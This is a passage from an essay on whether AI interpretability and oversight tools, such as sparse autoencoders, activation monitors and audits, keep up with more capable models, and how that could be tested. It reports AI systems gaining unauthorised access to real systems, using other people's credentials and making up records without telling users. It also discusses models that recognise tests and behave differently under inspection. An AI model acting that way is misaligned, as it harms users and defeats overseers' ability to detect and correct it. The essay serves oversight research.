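Gao and colleagues instead asked how much compute it would take to train a model with an ordinary loss of *L*₁. If every tenfold cut in training compute added 0.18 to the loss, the answer in this example would be a tenth of the original model's training compute. The losses are invented, but 98.2% and a tenth are the real scores for GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder.

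A steady score on this measure could be read as progress or as a continuing gap. Suppose a later model used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and its autoencoder also scored 10%. The readable version would perform about as well as the whole of GPT-4, which would be a big improvement in the tools. But it would still lag the later model by a factor of ten in compute, and the gap would include abilities that GPT-4 never had.

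Researchers don't seem to have reported this measure for later leading models, which leaves a single data point from 2024, too little to show a trend. Calculating the measure requires a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outsiders rarely have for the most capable systems. Some researchers still use the older measure. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters.

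Gao and colleagues did find a trend in the size of the autoencoder. For GPT-4 with 32 features active at a time, their fitted formula for the share of variation that an autoencoder with *n* features fails to reconstruct works out at about

error = 1.49 / *n*^0.163 + 0.20

An autoencoder with 16 million features would miss about 30% of the variation. One with 1.1 billion features, about 70 times as many, would still miss 25%. An autoencoder of any size would miss at least 20%, and allowing 128 active features would lower that minimum only to about 18%. This remainder may be harmless noise or structure that this kind of autoencoder can't represent. If it is structure, researchers will need a different method to keep pace.

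### The models did not wait

Meanwhile, models have been getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which bears directly on oversight. GPT-6 Astra seems able to solve far longer maths problems this way than GPT-5.6 Sol could. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better at this than earlier Claude models.

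Models are also doing more of the work of building their successors. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's own ratings, so it is a rough guide at best.

These numbers and an autoencoder's score measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap. But given these numbers, it is unsafe to assume that a tool that worked on a 2024 model works equally well on one from late 2026.

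### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he hoped for an MRI-style scan that would check for tendencies to deceive, power-seeking and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He thought such scans were likely to become a key part of how the company tests its most capable models.

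By December 2026, Anthropic was regularly using the tools in its safety work. Natural language autoencoders helped diagnose strange behaviour in Opus 4.6 before its release. Writing that month about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey says it has put significant effort into investigating real incidents, whose explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

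That is diagnosis, but the target was detection. Lindsey considers it urgent for the team to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The team has also moved away from its long-term programme of fully decomposing networks, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

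Public test results also fall short of the target. Even on AuditBench's easiest models, an auditor with tools that read or altered activations found the problem less than half the time, which is neither "most" nor reliable. The evidence available in December 2026 therefore suggests that Anthropic has not met the target, though a better auditor would probably score higher and Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't published. It has a few weeks left if "by 2027" means the start of the year, or about twelve months if it means the end.

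It may be hard to tell if Anthropic ever meets this target, because it doesn't define "most", "reliably" or "problems". The company set a clearer goal for its internal search for jailbreaks, which by 1 January 2027 had to match everything that participants in its bug bounty programme could find. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. Outsiders know what Anthropic was comparing, though they may dispute the comparison.

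In its safety roadmap, Anthropic promised assessments that draw on interpretability findings and test interpretability methods on intentionally misaligned models. Publishing the miss rate for each new model, using the same problems each time, would supply the missing record of how well the methods perform from one model to the next.

By its public account, OpenAI relies less on reading activations. Its *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. These findings come from watching what models do, so they can't help show whether interpretability is keeping pace with more capable models.

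### Results that should change minds

One direct test would be to keep the overseers fixed and plant the same problems in a series of increasingly capable models. Researchers could measure how the miss rate changes across the series, and include some models with no planted problem to check for false alarms. Engels and colleagues did something similar for oversight games when developing their Elo model, but this test would use tools that read the models' internals.

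If optimists are right that AI readers let the tools improve along with the models, the miss rate should stay roughly level for overseers who upgrade their readers. Pessimists should expect it to rise despite the upgrades. If missing concepts are the cause, it should rise fastest in the subjects where the system is furthest ahead of its overseers. A rise that was the same in every subject would suggest that the cause is scale or concealment.

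Predictions made in advance would test whether a reading tells people anything new. One team would examine a model's activations and another only its transcripts. Before anyone ran the model in a new set of situations, both teams would give an independent referee the probability *p* that it would misbehave in each. The referee could score each prediction as

(*p* − *outcome*)²

where the outcome is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the model misbehaves, a prediction of 80% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49.

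Optimists should expect the team with the activations to win, especially when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it, while pessimists should expect a tie or a lead that shrinks with each generation of models. So far the evidence favours the pessimists, because the comparison Bazzani and Mossing cite found that activations gave no advantage over the transcript.

A finding from OpenAI would suit this test. Models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would expect. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's belief about the purpose of a test partly explains the difference. A tool that could read that belief should be able to predict, before the model goes into use, which way its behaviour will shift and by how much.

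Audits by outsiders would remove another source of doubt, because a developer that plants the problems, builds the tools and reports the score has an interest in the result. Outsiders could look for naturally arising faults that the developer had found but not disclosed, and for faults that nobody knew about. Optimists should expect them to find most of the undisclosed faults, and to find more with access to activations than without. Pessimists should expect them to find mainly faults that show up in behaviour or in the training data.

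Two teams working separately could estimate how many problems they had both missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 problems and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so its 10 are probably about half of all the problems, which would make about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same kinds of problems.

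Outsiders have had far less access than this requires. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report's internal version, so they checked Anthropic's argument about its models rather than the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future, and Amodei has called for laws that would give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

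### Faults that come to light later

The most realistic evidence will come from comparing saved audit readings with problems that people discover only after a model has passed its checks. The share of serious problems that left no sign in the readings should fall from one model to the next if the tools are gaining ground, and rise if they are losing it.

Hindsight could spoil this test, because someone who knows what went wrong can usually find a reading that looks like an early sign of it. Reviewers should therefore see readings from both affected and unaffected models without being told which are which. Newer models will also look better than older ones because people have had less time to find their faults. A fair comparison would count only the problems found within, say, a year of each model's release.

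Some problems that surface late would not count as misses, because the developer already knew about the tendencies behind them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards but had not prevented them from causing harm on real systems. Better detection would have helped little unless it had also shown how far the models would go.

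Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on other unintended actions seen in evaluations and in the company's own use of Claude. Reviewers could start with cases like these if Anthropic kept the readings.

### Past the widest gap anyone has tested

Even if all these tests went well, overseers would know only how the tools perform up to the widest capability gap tested. A more capable model would create a wider gap. Overseers can't test the tools at that gap until the model exists, and by then they already have to decide whether to trust it.

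Extending the trend requires choosing its shape. In the invented table, the rate for each year's tools on that year's model falls from 60% to 55% to 50%. A straight line through those points reaches zero in 2036. The curve used in Elo ratings fits them almost equally well and gives about 12% in 2036. Three points are too few to tell which curve is right, and neither allows for a sudden change.

Extrapolation often works, particularly over short distances. A developer that tests its tools on every new model only has to extrapolate a short way each time. Autoencoder error followed a smooth curve across a wide range of sizes. OpenAI found that models that did better in its tests also tended to do better in real use, even when they behaved differently in the two settings. AI readers also seem to improve as models do. In *AI #193*, thezvi mentions a finding that AI reviewers of scientific papers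 catch over 50% of major errors, compared with 27% for human reviewers, and that their lead grows as models advance.

The same autoencoder research also shows how easily a trend can change. Gao and colleagues' smallest models were off the curve, and the formula fitted well only after they added a floor, which they had not initially expected. They also found that the amount of text needed to train an autoencoder grew more slowly than the autoencoder itself, and noted that this can't continue indefinitely. These problems arose even though nothing was pushing the activations to be hard to interpret.

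If a model responds to inspection, a tool's performance could drop much more suddenly. OpenAI warns that a test environment which seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Suppose a tool misses 2% of problems at every capability gap tested so far, and the next model is the first to recognise that it is being inspected. The tool might then miss 60%, with no warning in the earlier results. Extrapolation is therefore more reasonable for the scale problem, where difficulty probably grows with the amount there is to read, than for the strategic problem, where one new ability could make a tool fail after years of good results.

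The size of the capability increase from one model to the next also matters. Before training, a developer could decide how far beyond the tested range it will rely on its tools, and plan other safeguards for models past that limit. If progress accelerates, a single new model could pass the limit before anyone has rerun the tests. thezvi quotes a warning from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.
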